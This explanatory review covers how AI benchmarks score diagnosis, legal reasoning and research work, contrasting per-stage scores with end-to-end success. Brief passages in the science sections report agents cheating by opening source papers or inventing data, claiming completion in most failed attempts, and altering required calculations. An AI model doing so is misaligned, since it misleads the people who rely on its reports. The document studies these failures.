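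The two measures together also show what higher accuracy costs. Compared with the budget setting, the combined panels diagnosed 5.6 more cases per hundred correctly and spent $4,788 more per case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying for a curable cancer but hard to justify for a disease with no treatment, and a comparison of accuracy alone would favour the more expensive setting in both cases.

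Cost is still a rough measure of how well an AI chooses tests. Nori and colleagues note that a practical system would also have to account for invasiveness, risk, waiting times and which tests are available nearby. A cheap investigation can also be a poor one. Weaker models often spent little because they considered too few diseases and so never ordered the test that would have settled the case.

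SDBench also doesn't score the choice of tests separately from the diagnosis, so when a model names the wrong disease, the score doesn't show whether the model failed to order the decisive test or misread the result. Researchers could find out by giving the model the complete file for each case it got wrong, as MedR-Bench does.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in the version published in *Science*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that the AI's tests had lower estimated costs than the physicians'. The emergency cases matter because the journal's cases are exceptional by design.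 They probably came from a set drawn from anonymised hospital records, which is listed on the benchmark's official page, *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues.

### What the comparison with physicians measures

The first version of the study attracted attention because MAI-DxO's best setting was more than four times as accurate as the 21 physicians. But the physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the answers to the cases are on the internet. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues are core parts of medical practice, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions.

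In the newer version, where physicians could consult reference materials, MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians on the very hard cases and 1.7 times as accurate on the more typical ones. We can't attribute the whole rise in the physicians' score, from 20% to 36%, to the reference materials, since other conditions may have changed too. But the ratio depends on which cases the researchers choose and the conditions they set for the physicians. The AI's lead remains large in the fairer version, at 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones.

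Some of the remaining differences probably also favour the AI. All the physicians in the first study were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI with knowledge of every specialty should compete against one doctor or a whole hospital team. The physicians communicated through a text chat and never saw a patient. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, although the cases were difficult enough for a leading journal to publish.

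The difference in cases doesn't seem to have inflated the AI systems' lead over physicians in 2025. The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the main AI scores covered all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 had appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

Neither side's score shows how often a physician or an AI would be wrong in an ordinary clinic. *DxDirector* puts the rate of misdiagnosis in clinical practice at close to 20%, but physicians in the Microsoft study were wrong in 53% of even the more typical cases. Those cases may still have been harder than a normal day's work, or doctors may do worse when they have to investigate through a chat window. The two rates also come from different methods, so the gap between them is only a reason not to treat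 the physicians' 47% accuracy in the study as that of an average doctor.

The 2025 cases also include no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint that would have gone away by itself. An AI that finds a serious disease in everyone would lose no points for doing so on such a test. In a clinic it would cause many unnecessary investigations, and the benchmark can't measure how often MAI-DxO would make this mistake. 字母榜 reports that Microsoft plans to work with an American medical centre and have real patients use the system, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

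### Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

In SDBench, the decision to stop affects both measures, but neither isolates it. Stopping too late raises the bill, and stopping too early leads to more mistakes, but so does ordering the wrong tests. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tests the stopping decision directly. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, covers psychiatry, where a blood test or scan rarely settles the diagnosis and information arrives gradually.

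An invented case shows why timing matters. A patient arrives with low mood and poor sleep, which suggests depression. A later examination reveals periods of extreme energy and reckless spending, so the correct diagnosis may be bipolar disorder, which needs different treatment. A model that commits to a diagnosis after the first paragraph of the case description would miss the later evidence.

Safe-Psych contains 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Each has up to five sections, always in this order: symptoms on arrival, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests, and other relevant illnesses. The model receives the first section and can either diagnose, which ends the case, or request more information, in which case it receives the next section. It can also *abstain* (decline to diagnose), which is correct when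 even the complete note is insufficient. The next section is the same whatever the model requests, so the benchmark tests whether the model requests more information when it needs it, but not whether its questions are useful.

Two psychiatrists created the answer key by reading every note and deciding whether it had enough information to support a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made that possible. They agreed in 90.4% of cases on whether the information was sufficient. Where both thought it was, they agreed on the section in 94.1%. A third psychiatrist settled disagreements about sufficiency and about the diagnosis. When the first two disagreed about the section, the researchers used the earlier one.

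The psychiatrists could see the full note when they chose the section, so hindsight may have made the early symptoms seem more conclusive than they would have to a doctor who had seen nothing else. If so, the answer key permits diagnosis too early. The rule of using the earlier section has the same effect, and both make a model less likely to be counted as diagnosing prematurely.

The models still diagnosed too soon. When the prompt asked for a diagnosis and didn't mention other options, the vast majority of diagnoses came before the section the psychiatrists considered sufficient. When the first section was not enough, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 asked for more information more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time.

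That prompt may partly explain the result, because a model asked for a diagnosis may give its best guess where a doctor would write "suspected depression" and continue the examination. Presacan and colleagues therefore also used a prompt that told the models to diagnose only when the evidence was sufficient, ask for more evidence when it would help, and abstain if no reliable diagnosis was possible. With this prompt, the models made far fewer premature diagnoses and more at the right time, but they also failed to diagnose many patients whose notes contained enough information.

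The same trade-off appeared when the models received the complete note and were allowed to abstain. Most diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists judged to have too little information, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed more than 90% of them. Mistral was more cautious with these cases, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. Instructions to be careful seem mostly to have made the models less willing to diagnose in general, without making them much better at recognising which notes lacked enough information.

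An overall accuracy score for this decision would hide the problem, as it can in patent examination. The two psychiatrists agreed that 81% of the notes were sufficient and 9% were not, and disagreed about the rest, so a model that always gave a diagnosis would make the right choice in at least 81% of cases. Mistral would be wrong in nearly half of cases from excessive caution alone. Separate error rates for sufficient and insufficient notes are more informative, but the rate for insufficient notes depends on roughly a hundred patients and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

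Diagnoses made at the right time were more accurate than premature ones, but the two groups contain different patients, so this doesn't prove that waiting improved accuracy. Patients whose first symptoms were enough for a diagnosis may have been easier to diagnose. A comparison on the same patients is more convincing. In that comparison, the models were more accurate with the complete note than when they received it in sections and could stop early. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy with complete notes, but its accuracy fell the most when it had to decide when to stop.

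The models with the highest diagnostic accuracy were therefore not reliably better at judging when they knew enough. Two models trained for medicine were no better at this. Giving Gemini more time to reason improved its diagnoses, but it still abstained erratically. Newer models have replaced the strongest ones in the study, so the rates may be out of date.

The psychiatrists' disagreements limit how precisely anyone can score the diagnosis in these cases. When both considered the information sufficient, they assigned the same full diagnostic code in 79.9% of cases and the same broad group of disorders in 89.5%. Presacan and colleagues therefore treat the stopping decision as the main result and the diagnosis as a secondary one. The psychiatrists agreed more often on when there was enough evidence for a diagnosis than on the exact diagnosis.

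## Legal analysis: issue, rule, application and conclusion

Law students learn to write out their reasoning in a fixed order, whereas doctors often leave theirs unstated. American law schools call this order *IRAC*, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. In an invented example, a café mops its floor at lunchtime and puts out a small warning sign, half hidden by a plant. A customer slips, breaks her wrist and sues.

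The *issue* is the legal question the story raises, here whether the café did enough to keep its customers safe. The *rule* is the law that governs that question. Suppose it requires a business to take reasonable care to protect visitors from dangers it knows about. The *application* connects the rule to the facts. The café knew the floor was wet because its staff had mopped it at the busiest hour. They also put out a sign, which might have been enough, but customers couldn't see it. The *conclusion* is that the café is liable.

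Most of the judgment is in applying the rule. Two lawyers who agree on the issue and the rule may still disagree about whether a half-hidden sign amounts to reasonable care. A lawyer can also reach the right conclusion by applying the rule badly, for instance by arguing that the café must pay simply because the floor was wet. That argument would also make a café liable if it had roped off the wet area.

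### Sorting legal tasks by kind of reasoning

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) brought this vocabulary into AI testing with *LegalBench*. They objected that earlier benchmarks labelled any task involving legal text "legal reasoning", which told lawyers little about what a model could do. With help from legal professionals, they assembled 162 tasks from 36 data sources and sorted them into six types. Four follow IRAC: spotting issues, recalling rules, applying rules and reaching conclusions. The other two are interpreting legal texts and understanding how a legal argument works.

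They tested 20 models, all long out of date, but the classification has lasted. It is of limited use for stage testing because it sorts tasks rather than the steps of a single case. A model might spot issues in one set of disputes and recall rules for another, so the scores can't show whether a missed issue leads to a wrong conclusion.

### Appeals against patent examiners

*PILOT-Bench*, a benchmark from November 2025, comes closer because it tests AI on several stages of the same case. When a US patent examiner rejects an applicant's claims, the applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 18,000 of these appeals and prepared about 15,000 for testing.

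The Board's written decisions mix the two sides' arguments with its own opinion, which would reveal the answer. Jang and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the sentences and showed the tested models only the applicant's arguments and the examiner's findings, about 300 words each. Nobody checked the sorting by hand. The arguments also come from a summary the Board wrote after deciding the case, so the summary may favour the winning side.

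Each stage is a classification task:

- For the issue, the model names the sections of patent law in dispute. The labels are section 101 (what kinds of invention qualify), 102 (novelty), 103 (obviousness), 112 (clear and adequate description) and "others". A case can have several.
- For the rule, it predicts which procedural provisions the Board cited as authority, from nine labels.
- For the conclusion, it predicts the outcome, such as "affirmed" (the rejection stands), "reversed" or "affirmed in part".

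The table shows the best of the nine models at each stage. *Micro-F1* is one F1 score calculated over the labels from all cases. The last column shows what a program would score by always giving the most common label, calculated from the published label frequencies. For the issue and the rule, this calculation assumes that every case has at least one label.

| Stage | Measure | Best model | Most common label | Always giving that label |
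|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Micro-F1 | 0.80 (o3) | Section 103 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| Rule | Micro-F1 | 0.69 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | "Others" | at least 0.77 |
| Conclusion | Accuracy | 0.59 (o3) | "Affirmed" | 0.54 |

Only the issue scores are clearly better than the fixed answer. The five commercial models named exactly the right set of sections in 56% to 60% of cases. Naming the sections may be easier than spotting an issue in a client's story, since an examiner's findings will often name the section or use its wording.

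The rule stage tests whether a model can identify the procedural rule the Board cited, rather than the law a lawyer would expect. The law that decides most of these appeals, such as the requirement that an invention not be obvious, is already the answer at the issue stage. One of the rule labels, section 41.50(b), covers cases in which the Board adds its own new ground for rejection. A model can't tell from the parties' arguments that this rule applies, so it has to guess what the Board did.

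The rule scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When Jang and colleagues stopped marking which side made each argument, Claude Sonnet 4's share of exactly right answers rose from 49% to 78%. When they kept the marking and added the text of the patent claims, GPT-4o's share fell from 63% to under 1%. Changes this large are unlikely to reflect knowledge of the law.

Jang and colleagues scored the three tasks independently and did not report whether models were more likely to reach the right conclusion in cases where they got the issue and rule right. The averages suggest only a loose connection. The small T5 model was the weakest at both spotting issues and reaching conclusions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best rule score and the second-best issue score, and only 51% of its conclusions were right, fewer than if it had always answered "affirmed". Solar Pro 2 had the lowest issue score of the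 commercial models, yet 54% of its conclusions were right, apparently because it answered "affirmed" almost every time.

A close connection would be surprising, because knowing that a dispute is about obviousness doesn't settle whether the invention is obvious. The Board decides that by applying the law to the facts, the stage that PILOT-Bench leaves out.

### Why application goes unmeasured

Jang and colleagues explain that application takes several steps of reasoning and doesn't fit a classification task. They plan to test it later by having models write text. The patent office's records already contained labels for the other three stages, but experts would have had to write an answer key for application.

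In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report paying legal experts about $154,000 to write reference answers and scoring criteria for 872 questions in a Chinese legal benchmark, or about $177 per question. At that rate, criteria for PILOT-Bench's 15,000 appeals would cost about $2.7 million, and American patent lawyers would probably charge more.

An easier solution is to turn application into a question with an answer key, but this can change what the test measures. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) tests application by asking models to rank rules by authority and relevance and give a short explanation. The paper acknowledges that this task goes only slightly beyond recalling rules.

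Judges' written reasons could also provide an answer key for the application step. The Board's opinions, which PILOT-Bench had to hide from the models, contain the Board's own application and could have been used this way. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) made keys from 24,406 Korean court judgments, using a language model to turn each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, an insurer had to pay only if a death was accidental, which depended on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external. A model grader then checked whether the tested model's reasoning covered each issue and reached the same conclusion on it as the court.

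This lets researchers compare stages within a case. Models were much less likely to be right about an issue when they had missed all of its sub-questions or got some of them wrong. They were also more likely to reach the correct final order when they covered more of the issues and answered more of them correctly. Lee and colleagues interpret this as cause and effect, but difficult cases could lower scores at both stages without one causing the other.

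To get clear answers, however, Lee and colleagues excluded cases in which the result depended on the judge's discretion. Their filter removed any judgment that mentioned compensation for damages or the share of negligence, so it would probably have removed the café case.

Test builders can also invent the cases. In *RuleTrek*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 240 problems from real rules on subjects including tax, public procurement, software and games. They scattered the facts over several files, and experts checked that each problem had only one answer. Each model answered the problems twice, once with the applicable rules supplied as a reference input and once after finding the rules itself. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of eleven models, scored 60.4% with the rules supplied and 55.3% without them. Supplying the rules raised the other models' scores by between 3 and 10 points. Most of the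 errors therefore remained even when the models had the right rules, and must have come from collecting the facts or applying the rules to them.

This is good evidence that application deserves its own test. But Yuan and colleagues required a single answer, which excluded disagreements like the one over the half-hidden sign. Like Lee and colleagues, they obtained an answer key for application by choosing cases that required less judgment.

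### Grading the application itself

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from four German universities, keeps the disputed cases and grades the reasoning with a rubric. German law students write case solutions in four steps that resemble IRAC. They state the legal norm to examine, define its terms, connect the facts to each term, and give the result. The third step, *Subsumtion*, corresponds to application in IRAC.

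The main collection has 581 exam-style cases with expert solutions, all published in a law journal, so some may have been in the models' training data. Another 15 cases are new. The models write complete solutions, and GPT-5.4-mini scores them on ten criteria, including issue identification, legal grounding, Subsumtion (applying the rule to the facts) and the correctness of the result. The total score out of 100 determines the grade, and 50 is a pass. On the published cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.8 and passed 83%, GPT-5.4 averaged 60.4 and passed 78%, and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 50.1 and passed 45%.

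*BenGER* scores application separately, but it doesn't quite test it as a separate stage. Each model works from its own output from earlier stages, so if it misses an issue, it has nothing to apply the law to. A single judge also gives all ten scores after reading the whole solution, so a good overall impression may raise each score.

The Chinese benchmark *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores conclusions, facts, reasoning and statutes separately in 750 case analyses. The most useful comparison is between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which earned almost the same share of the points for conclusions, 69.9% and 69.8%, but different shares for reasoning, 60.4% and 65.5%. Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which made neither model, though its Qwen models were also tested.

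One example concerns a divorced couple who continued to live together and then disputed some lottery winnings. The model's answer got full marks for its conclusions, but it challenged the validity of a receipt only on grounds of fraud, overlooking the possibility of a serious mistake, and left out a relevant statute. A judge without a rubric gave the answer 76.5 points out of 80, while a judge with one gave it 49.

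### How far the rubric closes the gap

A rubric makes application measurable, but its scores can only be as precise as experts' agreement about what good legal work is. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In *BenGER* itself, three people graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it, and the model judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.76. This correlation is respectable given how much people disagree, but it doesn't show how well the judge assesses Subsumtion.

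German examination law forbids examiners from penalising the same error twice, as Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*. If a student wrongly decides that any warning sign is enough, the examiner can deduct points for that decision but must judge the later steps in light of it. The examiner also may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer. Both rules would help a rubric score application fairly, but Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on either kind of case.

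*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and two companies, including the legal AI firm Harvey, raises a more serious doubt about rubrics. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored some of the documents with expert rubrics and compared others in pairs. The rubric scores hardly reproduced the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 is perfect, while the comparisons reached 0.91. The gap was smaller for individual judgments: the document intended to be better came out ahead 67% of the time in comparisons and 54% with rubrics. The intended levels are also only a stand-in for quality, since the researchers created them by giving the same model different prompts.

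Comparing whole documents shows which one is better but not which part of the analysis made it better. Testers could instead give two models the same facts, issue and rule, and have lawyers compare only the applications. In the café example, the lawyers would read two arguments about the sign and choose the better one, and nobody would have to write down in advance what a good argument must contain.

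## Scientific research: from single steps to a complete experiment

Unlike a legal argument, a computational experiment produces code, logs and measurements that a program can check. Test builders can therefore score dozens of small parts of a research task as well as whether the whole task came out right, and the two scores often differ widely.

### Research programs written one function at a time

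*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns scientists' own research scripts into 80 programming problems in fields such as optics, quantum chemistry and ecology. It reserves 15 for development and tests models on the other 65. Scientists divided each problem into subproblems, typically three and at most fifteen. For each subproblem, the model writes a function, a piece of code with a defined input and output. The benchmark runs the function and compares its output with that of the scientists' solution. Some tests also check for a known scientific result, such as the temperature at which a simple model of a magnet changes phase.

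A subproblem counts as solved if its function passes the tests. The whole problem counts as solved only if every function passes and the combined program works. A model that gets five of six functions right earns credit for five subproblems but none for the whole problem.

Later functions often build on earlier ones. The tester can supply the scientists' code for the earlier steps (a reference input) or let the model continue from its own code. In their standard setup, Tian and colleagues carried over the model's own code and withheld the optional background texts that explain the science. The best model of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then solved 26.0% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the whole problems, or three out of 65. GPT-4o solved 25.0% of the subproblems and one whole problem.

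When models were given the scientists' correct code for earlier steps, they generally did better on subproblems with more of those steps, up to about nine. But a subproblem with five earlier steps is a different task from one with none, so this comparison doesn't measure how much a model's own mistakes hurt its performance.

By mid-2026, the leading models had stalled at about 60% of subproblems. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) traced much of this to flaws in the benchmark. They reworked the science behind all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, of which 192 could make a correct solution fail. In one problem, the instructions said to leave out the boundary of an optical filter, but the stored answer included it. Another test required closer agreement than a computer's standard number format allows. Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer,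 corrected the others and ran twelve models on both versions. The table includes the best of the twelve and, for comparison, the best model of 2024.

| Model and test | Background text | Subproblems solved | Whole problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original test | yes | 35.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original test | yes | 58.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected test | yes | 98.3% | 92.2% |
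| GPT-5.5, corrected test | yes | 95.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.5, corrected test | no | 82.6% | 65.6% |

The 192 defects affected 54% of the subproblems but 91% of the whole problems, because one faulty subproblem makes the whole problem faulty. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies errors in the answer key as well as the model's errors. For the models of 2026, most of the gap between the two scores came from defects in the test.

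The comparison with 2024 is inexact for two reasons. Hu and colleagues say that models could use the scientists' code for earlier steps when working on later ones, which would be easier than Tian and colleagues' standard set-up. The same team also found, corrected and reviewed the defects. But one model's score rose from 23.4% to 92.2% on the same problems, so a change in the model or the set-up can't explain the improvement.

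Whole problems are still hard without the background texts. One problem gave an unusual form of an equation, and all three models examined replaced it with the textbook form.

### Experiments that have to be right in every part

Writing a program is only one part of an experiment. In *EXP-Bench*, Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 461 experiments from 51 published AI papers and gave agents the research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent had 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A model judge compared the design, code and conclusion with the paper's. For many attempts, the researchers also ran the agent's code in a clean environment to see whether it worked.

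The table shows three models, all using the same agent software, OpenHands. In the last column, an experiment succeeds only if its design, implementation and conclusion are correct and its code runs.

| Model | Design | Implementation | Code runs | Conclusion | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
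| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

The best figure in the last column, 0.5%, amounts to about two experiments out of the 420 whose code the researchers ran.

Part of the drop comes from a change in what the columns measure. The design and implementation scores are the average share of criteria met, not the share of designs or programs that were fully correct. If every design met a fifth of its criteria, the design score would be 20% even though no design was complete. Tasks average about 28 criteria, so even a very good attempt can easily miss one.

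The parts also have to succeed on the same task. If their successes are independent, the chances multiply, as they do across the patent examiner's stages, but the parts can succeed together even less often than that. Amazon's Nova Pro met 19.5% of the implementation criteria, and its code ran in 26.8% of the 56 attempts checked, but no attempt combined a correct implementation with code that ran. A program that leaves out the difficult part of an experiment is often easier to run. Kon and colleagues also found that agents could write a plausible conclusion without a valid experiment behind it, so some of the successes in the separate columns did not help complete an experiment.

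Kon and colleagues added the requirements one at a time. The average score across all agents was 20.6% when attempts only had to pass a check for cheating, such as opening the original paper or inventing data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. The last requirement lowered the score least only because so few attempts were left for it to eliminate.

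The strict figure may be somewhat too low, because the answer key follows the original paper and a sound experiment with a different design could lose points. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code ran in only a third of the attempts checked, and o3-mini's in 15%, so a more generous key could not have raised their share of complete experiments above those rates.

### How a tree of requirements becomes one number

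If a test gives credit only for complete success, most attempts look equally bad. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gives partial credit instead. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers and must replicate its experiments from scratch, without the authors' code. It submits a program that should reproduce the results, and the testers run it on a fresh machine so that numbers typed in by the agent don't pass as results.

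The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top requirement is to replicate the paper's main contributions. It branches into the separate contributions, which divide further until each end point, or *leaf*, is a yes-or-no requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Some leaves require that the code for a step is correct, some that it ran, and some that the result agrees with the paper. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. One of each paper's authors helped write its tree. Every requirement is weighted by its importance relative to the others on the same branch.

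A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of those directly below it:

score = sum of (weight × score below) ÷ sum of weights.

The calculation works upwards, and the result at the top is the replication score. In an invented example, a paper claims that a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate than the standard method does. An agent writes and runs all the code, but in its run the new method does no better than the standard one.

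| Branch and weight | Leaves and weights | Met? | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 4 | New method, 2; standard method, 1; data preparation, 1 | All yes | 1 |
| Running, 3 | Both classifiers trained, 2; accuracy recorded, 1 | All yes | 1 |
| Results, 2 | Standard method's accuracy agrees with the paper, 1; new method is more accurate, 3 | Yes; no | 0.25 |

The total is (4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 9, or 83%. The agent failed to reproduce the paper's only claim, yet its score looks like that of a nearly complete replication. The leaf for that claim has three-quarters of the weight on a branch with two-ninths of the total, so an agent that fails it loses only a sixth of the available score. Even if the results branch had a weight of 7, half of the total, the agent would score 62.5%.

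Starace and colleagues included requirements for writing and running code so that scores would rise gradually before any agent could match a paper's results. In their main set-up, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a replication score of 21.0%. It scored 35.4% on writing code, 1.8% on running it and 0.7% on matching results. With instructions that kept it working to the end of the allotted time, OpenAI's o1 scored higher overall, at 24.4%, but got 0.0% on results.

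People also found it much easier to write the code than to match the results. Machine-learning researchers who had or were studying for a doctorate attempted a few of the papers, and Starace and colleagues kept the best of three attempts at each. On three papers, these human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The human attempts scored 72.4% on code but 8.9% on results. A low results score alone is therefore not evidence that an agent is worse than a competent researcher.

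### Checking the judge leaf by leaf

Grading a single attempt by hand can take tens of hours, so a model judge, o3-mini, decides whether each leaf is met. To check the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared its verdicts with their own. Its F1 was 0.83, against 0.49 for random verdicts. The larger model o1 was only slightly better, at 0.84, and cost $830 per paper instead of $66.

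The judge did best on results, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst on code, with 0.72, even though the agents earned most of their points for code. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a judge that was consistently too generous about code would raise every total. F1 doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes lean in one direction.

OpenAI also offers a cheaper version of the benchmark that scores only the code leaves and never runs the code. On this version, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Models have become much better at writing research code, but this version doesn't test whether the code reproduces a paper's findings. Among o1's attempts, scores on the cheaper version were only weakly related to scores on the full one.

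### Requests in the middle of a project

ARE-bench, published in November 2026, tests current models on smaller pieces of real research. Lin and colleagues recorded researchers working with AI agents on their own projects and turned 75 of their requests into tasks. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project folder as it was when the researcher made the request, including old drafts and failed attempts. Each task has about 16 yes-or-no checks on average. The table shows results for four of the seven models, averaged over three attempts at every task.

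| Model | Average share of checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 25.8% |

Claude and DeepSeek are less than one point apart on individual checks but 17 points apart on complete tasks, so DeepSeek's failed checks must be spread over more tasks than Claude's. For someone who needs finished work, this difference matters more than the average check score. GPT-6.1-Sol completed so many tasks because its failed checks were also concentrated in relatively few of them. If they had been spread at random, it would have completed only about 30% of the tasks.

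Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed attempts, 47 missed only one or two checks. Some of these may need only a quick correction, but a small number of misses can ruin the work. In one task, a researcher asked for a fix to a program that had stopped training properly. Two attempts got the training going again. One passed all 20 checks. The other passed 16 because it had changed calculations that the researcher's method required, so the program no longer tested that method.

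The share of tasks a model completes also depends on which checks the benchmark includes. When Lin and colleagues counted only the checks on the request itself and on general professional standards, DeepSeek, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each completed about 69% of the tasks. When they added requirements from earlier decisions and the project's files, the figures fell to 40%, 32% and 28%.

Lin and colleagues also scored seven stages of research separately, counting a stage as passed only if the model passed every check for it. The seven models' average pass rates were lowest for running experiments (57%) and designing them (59%), compared with 71% for code and 86% for preparing data and software. The high figure for preparation is partly due to the scoring, because tasks that involve preparation have only about two checks for it. Design and code have between six and seven checks each, so design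 does seem harder than code.

Following a single task from start to finish gives some idea of where errors come from. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had nine systems carry out a project on decoding movement from brain recordings, with ten claims to establish. Every system scored lower on running the experiments than on designing and planning them. In the first run, systems reported success on as many as eight claims, but none met the criteria for more than four. When general-purpose agents started each stage from the paper's own outputs for earlier stages, their overall scores rose in every run. Some of the weakness at later stages therefore came from earlier ones, as in the fruit-fly study.

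### Whether the gap has narrowed

On SciCode, the gap between scores on subproblems and whole problems has narrowed. With the background texts provided, the best model of 2024 solved a percentage of whole problems about a third as high as its percentage of subproblems. On the corrected test, GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores are only six points apart. But these are short programming problems, and part of the change comes from correcting the test.

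For longer work, the best comparison over time is E2E-Bench-Hard, a set of 40 AI research tasks that run from a hypothesis to a written report. Earlier agents completed up to about 70% of the required steps on average, and the best of them finished 3% of the tasks. In September 2026, *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues) reported a system that completed 82.1% of the required steps and finished four tasks, or 10%. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew from about 67 to 72 percentage points.

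This widening is expected at this level. Suppose a task has 12 requirements and an agent meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 70% per requirement, it finishes about 1% of tasks, a gap of 69 points. The gap grows to 73 points at 80% per requirement, then shrinks to 41 points at 95% and 10 points at 99%. A wider gap can therefore be a sign of progress, and the share of finished tasks is a better guide to how much work an agent can take over.

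The step score alone can also give credit for work that was never done. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of research benchmarks, describes a control agent that runs no experiments. On the same family of tasks, this agent earns partial credit for steps but finishes no task.

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI company Apodex, shows the widest recent gap between average scores and completed tasks. It tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows, such as measuring how fast cells close a wound in a series of microscope images. The best average score was 87.9 out of 100, but no model completed more than 20.6% of the tasks. In electrochemistry, the best average was 94.9, but no model completed any of the six tasks.

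Near-perfect average scores without a single success are a reason to check the grading as well as the models, especially after the audit of SciCode. A task counts as complete only if it scores at least 99.9. Where a model judge decides, the score is the average of three readings, so a one-point deduction in one reading lowers it to 99.7 and the task fails. The judge found shortfalls in 85% of the failed electrochemistry attempts but only 43% of those in quantum chemistry, where the best model completed 60% of the tasks. The judged requirements may be harder to meet, but an overly strict judge could also have caused some of the failures.

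The agents' own reports are little help in identifying incomplete work. Su and colleagues found words claiming completion in the final messages of 75.5% of 849 failed attempts and 90.1% of successful ones.

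## Business projects in which each task builds on the last

Most of these research benchmarks give the agent its question and data at the start. In a client's project, documents arrive late, the client changes their mind, and a new figure can make a finished spreadsheet wrong. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents cope with such changes over whole projects, from the first brief to the handover of the final files. Its 11 projects include a refinancing, an interior design review and a forensic investigation of payments. Together they contain 150 subtasks, or stages, each scored separately.

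### Rebuilding real projects

Thirteen experts, including lawyers and investment bankers, supplied records of real projects that had lasted weeks or months. The records contained source documents, intermediate and final files, feedback, and the standards for accepting the work. The researchers used these records to divide each project into 6 to 21 subtasks and to schedule when the agent would receive each document. They filled gaps in the records with reconstructed material and assumptions about the scenario.

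They then traced which subtasks depend on which earlier files, and based some of the criteria for those files on what the later work needs. A debt figure is little use in a financial model without the borrower, the date and the units. Finally, the experts checked that each subtask accurately reflected the business, that an agent could complete it with the documents available at that point, and that the criteria matched the instructions.

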